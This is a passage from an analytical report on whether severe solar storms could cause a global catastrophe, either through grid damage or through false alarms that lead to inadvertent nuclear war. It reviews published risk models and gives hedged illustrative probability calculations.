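The earlier estimate looks too high on its own evidence. Researchers have identified about five particle bursts in the past 9,200 years, which implies a 5% chance of at least one per century. Even if every burst ended industrial civilisation, the risk would be only half the earlier estimate. Undiscovered bursts could raise the rate, but particle bursts are a poor guide to the geomagnetic storms that threaten power grids.

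The 2024 view has better support but is still partly a judgement, because the team never corrected the model, which also left out cascading failures. The statement is somewhat more credible coming from ALLFED, since an organisation that prepares for food disasters has little to gain from dismissing a possible cause. But ALLFED also used the statement to explain why it would not spend more money on the study.

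Jehn (2025), in *Auroras, space weather and the threat to critical infrastructure*, reached a similar conclusion. He expects transformer damage in certain regions but sees no "realistic pathway to a global blackout". He has co-written work with Denkenberger, so his opinion is not fully independent.

Jehn's review also shows how uncertain the economic losses are. He roughly scaled up the losses in two published studies to those of a worldwide storm like that of 1859. This gave about $660 billion from a British study and $5–10 trillion from a study of global supply chains. Only the top of that range reaches the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered clearly enough for a global catastrophe. But Jehn notes that the British study counted lost business and not the wider harm of a week-long blackout. Neither study covered the loss of satellites.

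### American law and official assessments

The U.S. Congress passed a law in December 2022 that requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Under the law, officials must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and severe climate change, among other threats. Solar storms do not appear to be on the list. A Senate bill of the same name gave a similar list as examples, so its definition of global catastrophic threats could include others.

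RAND's assessment (2024) focused on artificial intelligence and the five natural or military hazards that the law names. It did not treat solar storms as a separate subject, but it covered nuclear war, which would be a global risk whether or not a misread solar storm started it.

*Space Weather*, a chapter of the US government's 2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment, assessed solar storms as a national rather than a global risk. It estimated that a storm like that of 1859 would cause 90 to 2,000 deaths and economic losses of $5.7 billion to $2 trillion, and would displace up to 40 million people from their homes for two days or more.

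The lower figure for deaths comes from New York City, where researchers found about 90 more deaths than normal during the August 2003 blackout. For the upper figure, the assessment team assumed that 40 million people would lose power for an average of 30 days. That is 1.2 billion person-days, or 24 times as many as in 2003, and multiplying 90 deaths by 24 gives about 2,000.

The team warned that the estimate of 2,000 deaths was almost certainly far too low. Deaths would probably accelerate as supplies ran out. But even a toll a hundred times higher would be 200,000, or 2% of the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind. The assessment therefore supports treating a storm as a possible national disaster, but gives little reason to expect a global one from the blackout alone.

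### A model of nuclear war by mistake

A nuclear war could reach a global scale much more directly. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it mistakenly believed the other had attacked. They note that a war involving much of either arsenal could severely reduce food production for years.

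The model follows a false alarm through the American warning system and assumes that Russia's works in roughly the same way. A sign of attack from one type of sensor leads officers to hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch. In simplified form,

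λ(war) = λ(alarm) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where λ(alarm) is the yearly rate of false alarms, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that an alarm passes each of the two steps up to an attack conference, and p₃ is the chance that leaders then launch.

Barrett and colleagues calculated the risk separately for calm periods and crises. They also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but this added little to the risk. The table gives the main inputs. The averages for launch decisions follow from the probability curves the team chose.

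| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russia crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban Missile Crisis as one clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Display conferences | 43–255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat conferences | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain a display-level alarm | 1–6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
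| Chance of launch after an attack conference in calm times | 33% on average | One case, in Russia in 1995, with no launch |
| Chance of launch after an attack conference in a crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

Because many inputs were uncertain, the team ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from each input's range. The average result was a 2% chance of inadvertent war per year, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. About half the average risk came from crises, even though very little time was spent in crisis. When the team assumed that leaders would never launch during calm periods, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

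The launch probabilities do a lot of the work here, and almost no evidence supports them. If something has never happened in n opportunities, and every probability seemed equally likely beforehand, its average estimated probability is

1 / (n + 2)

This method gives a probability of 50% with no past cases, and 33% with the single case of 1995, when Russian leaders considered responding to what turned out to be a Norwegian research rocket. These figures reflect a lack of evidence, and they probably overstate how readily a president would start a nuclear war. If the true probabilities were ten times lower, the estimated risk of war would also be about ten times lower.

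If the risk of nuclear war were 2% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of avoiding one for the 37 years that Barrett and colleagues considered, so the absence of a nuclear war so far does not rule out a risk that high. They recommend paying more attention to the range of results than to any single figure. Some of their inputs are probably too high, but the model also omits many ways in which a war could start. Their alarm counts were already about 30 years old in 2013, because NORAD had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

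### Whether solar interference fits the model

The model includes a general category for the "usual" kinds of false alarm. Barrett and colleagues mention weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes as causes. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* lists exercises, weather and malfunctions as events that a country might misinterpret. Solar interference could belong in this category, but the counts cover only the seven years from 1977 to 1983. They would reflect any routine interference from those years but provide almost no information about a rare, extreme event.

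*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 routes to nuclear war, including a "nonmilitary event" that looks like an attack. Its timeline of 60 historical incidents includes a solar storm. The paper does not estimate any probabilities, partly because experts disagree about how close these incidents came to war. Some historians think that several came very close, while others think that none did after 1945.

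The research most relevant to solar storms may be the treatment of sensor failures. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair on how NORAD judged a threat. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. During a nuclear crisis, it was also prepared to count jamming or an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign.

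A solar radio burst could have been very dangerous under these rules. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, and radars blinded by the Sun could have supplied the second sign, so dual phenomenology would have offered much less protection than in peacetime. Russian doctrine was somewhat similar, in that an attack on key parts of the warning system could count as the start of a first strike. These accounts describe procedures from the Cold War and the years soon after, and current rules may differ.

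Solar interference also lasts longer than the alarms in the model. If the average time needed to explain an alarm is y minutes, the chance that it is still unexplained after w minutes is

e^(−w/y)

If alarms lasted 3.5 minutes on average, only 0.3% would outlast a decision time of 20 minutes. If they lasted ten minutes on average, 14% would, about 40 times as many. Officers needed about ten minutes to recognise the interference as natural in May 1967, according to Al Buckles.

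Leaders may also have much less than 20 minutes. In the model, they would most likely have 3.25 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent submarine attack on the United States during a crisis, and even ordinary alarms would last longer than that 40% of the time. Because decision times are so short, moving each country's missile submarines away from the other's coast could reduce the median risk of war from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, according to Barrett and colleagues. It would also give officers more time to recognise a solar disturbance.

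The assumption that alarms arrive independently at a constant rate is a poor fit for alarms caused by the Sun. One solar burst can disturb several radars in the same hour, possibly those of both countries. Each side might then see the other raise its readiness and take this as further evidence of an attack. A better model would include solar disturbances as a separate cause that could set off several alarms at once.

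### An illustrative calculation

A short chain of probabilities shows how such an estimate might work. The numbers here are illustrative, and only the first has much evidence behind it. Suppose that:

- a severe storm occurs once every 150 years
- there is a 10% chance that an acute nuclear crisis is under way at the time
- there is a 1% chance that someone in command misreads the storm as an attack
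- there is a 10% chance that this mistake leads to the use of nuclear weapons.

The yearly probability is

1/150 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.00000067

or about 7 in 10 million. Over a century, that is about 1 in 15,000. It is also about 30,000 times lower than the average estimate by Barrett and colleagues for inadvertent war from all the causes in their model.

Using one nuclear weapon would not necessarily cause a global catastrophe. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model by the engineer Martin Hellman, who assumed a 10–50% chance that a first nuclear use in a US–Russia crisis would lead to full-scale war. Applying that range here would reduce the result to between 0.7 and 3.3 in 10 million a year.

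Because the calculation multiplies its inputs together, making any one input ten times larger makes the answer ten times larger. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Reason to consider it | Yearly chance of nuclear use, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting values | 6.7 |
| Event every 10 years | A radio burst might be enough to cause a false alarm | 100 |
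| Event every 1,000 years | The longest estimate for a storm like that of 1859 | 1.0 |
| Crisis 0.1% of the time | Roughly what the inputs of Barrett and colleagues imply | 0.07 |
| 10% chance of misreading | Officers do not know about the solar activity | 67 |
| 0.1% chance of misreading | Forecasters reach every command quickly | 0.7 |
| 50% chance of nuclear use | The average launch probability that Barrett and colleagues used for a crisis | 33 |
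| 1% chance of nuclear use | Leaders are very reluctant to act on a warning | 0.7 |

The chance of a crisis depends heavily on how a crisis is defined. Barrett and colleagues meant something like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which at their most likely rate would be under way only about 0.1% of the time. A figure of 10% makes more sense for a looser definition that covers several pairs of nuclear rivals. But a less acute crisis should also carry a lower chance of misreading and nuclear use, so an estimate that uses the looser definition should lower those chances too.

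Combining the highest values in the table gives a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, and combining the lowest gives 1 in 100 billion. That is a range of 50 million times, and the available evidence does little to narrow it. The figure of 7 in 10 million is therefore useful for seeing what the answer depends on, but it shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of the risk.

### Why the inputs may depend on each other

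Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of misreading, for example, has to be the chance during a crisis, not the average over all times. Baum and colleagues point out that leaders are more likely to believe a false threat when tensions are high. Suppose the 1% in the example is an average over all times, and misreadings happen only in crises. Because crises take up 10% of the time, the chance of misreading during one would be 10%, and the final answer would be ten times higher.

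The last two steps are also linked, because a storm that causes a radar misreading could also disrupt the radio and satellite communications that officers need to correct it. If that disruption doubled the chance that a misreading led to nuclear use, on top of the tenfold increase above, the result would be about 130 in 10 million.

Some links between factors would lower the risk. A storm as strong as that of 1859 would probably be in the news for hours before the CME arrived, so officers would have an obvious explanation when equipment began to fail. Radio bursts come without such warning, but they are much more common. An estimate that combined the high frequency of bursts with the low chance of misreading a well-publicised storm would confuse two different events.

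The timing of a crisis is closer to independent of the timing of a storm, because politics does not affect the Sun. But a storm could help create a crisis if a government blamed an enemy for damaged satellites or a regional blackout. Mistakes can also happen outside a crisis, as in May 1967, when tensions were high but the superpowers were not in a direct confrontation. The illustrative chain leaves out calm periods, although these account for about half of the average risk in the model by Barrett and colleagues.

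An analyst who picks a reasonable-looking middle value for every uncertain input can also end up with a risk estimate that is much too low. Suppose the chance of misreading is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The middle value on a logarithmic scale is 1%, but the average is just over 5%, so the expected risk is about five times as high as an estimate based on the middle value. For the same reason, the average in the model by Barrett and colleagues is about twice the median.

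No published study appears to have used evidence to estimate the whole chain from solar storm to global catastrophe. Oughton and colleagues describe their power grid model as the "first end-to-end quantification" of the social and economic impacts of space weather, but it estimates only the daily economic loss and does not cover command, war or deaths. The nuclear models start much later in the chain, with a false alarm. To connect them, researchers would need to know how often solar activity produces serious false alarms, and armed forces have released very little of the information needed to work this out.
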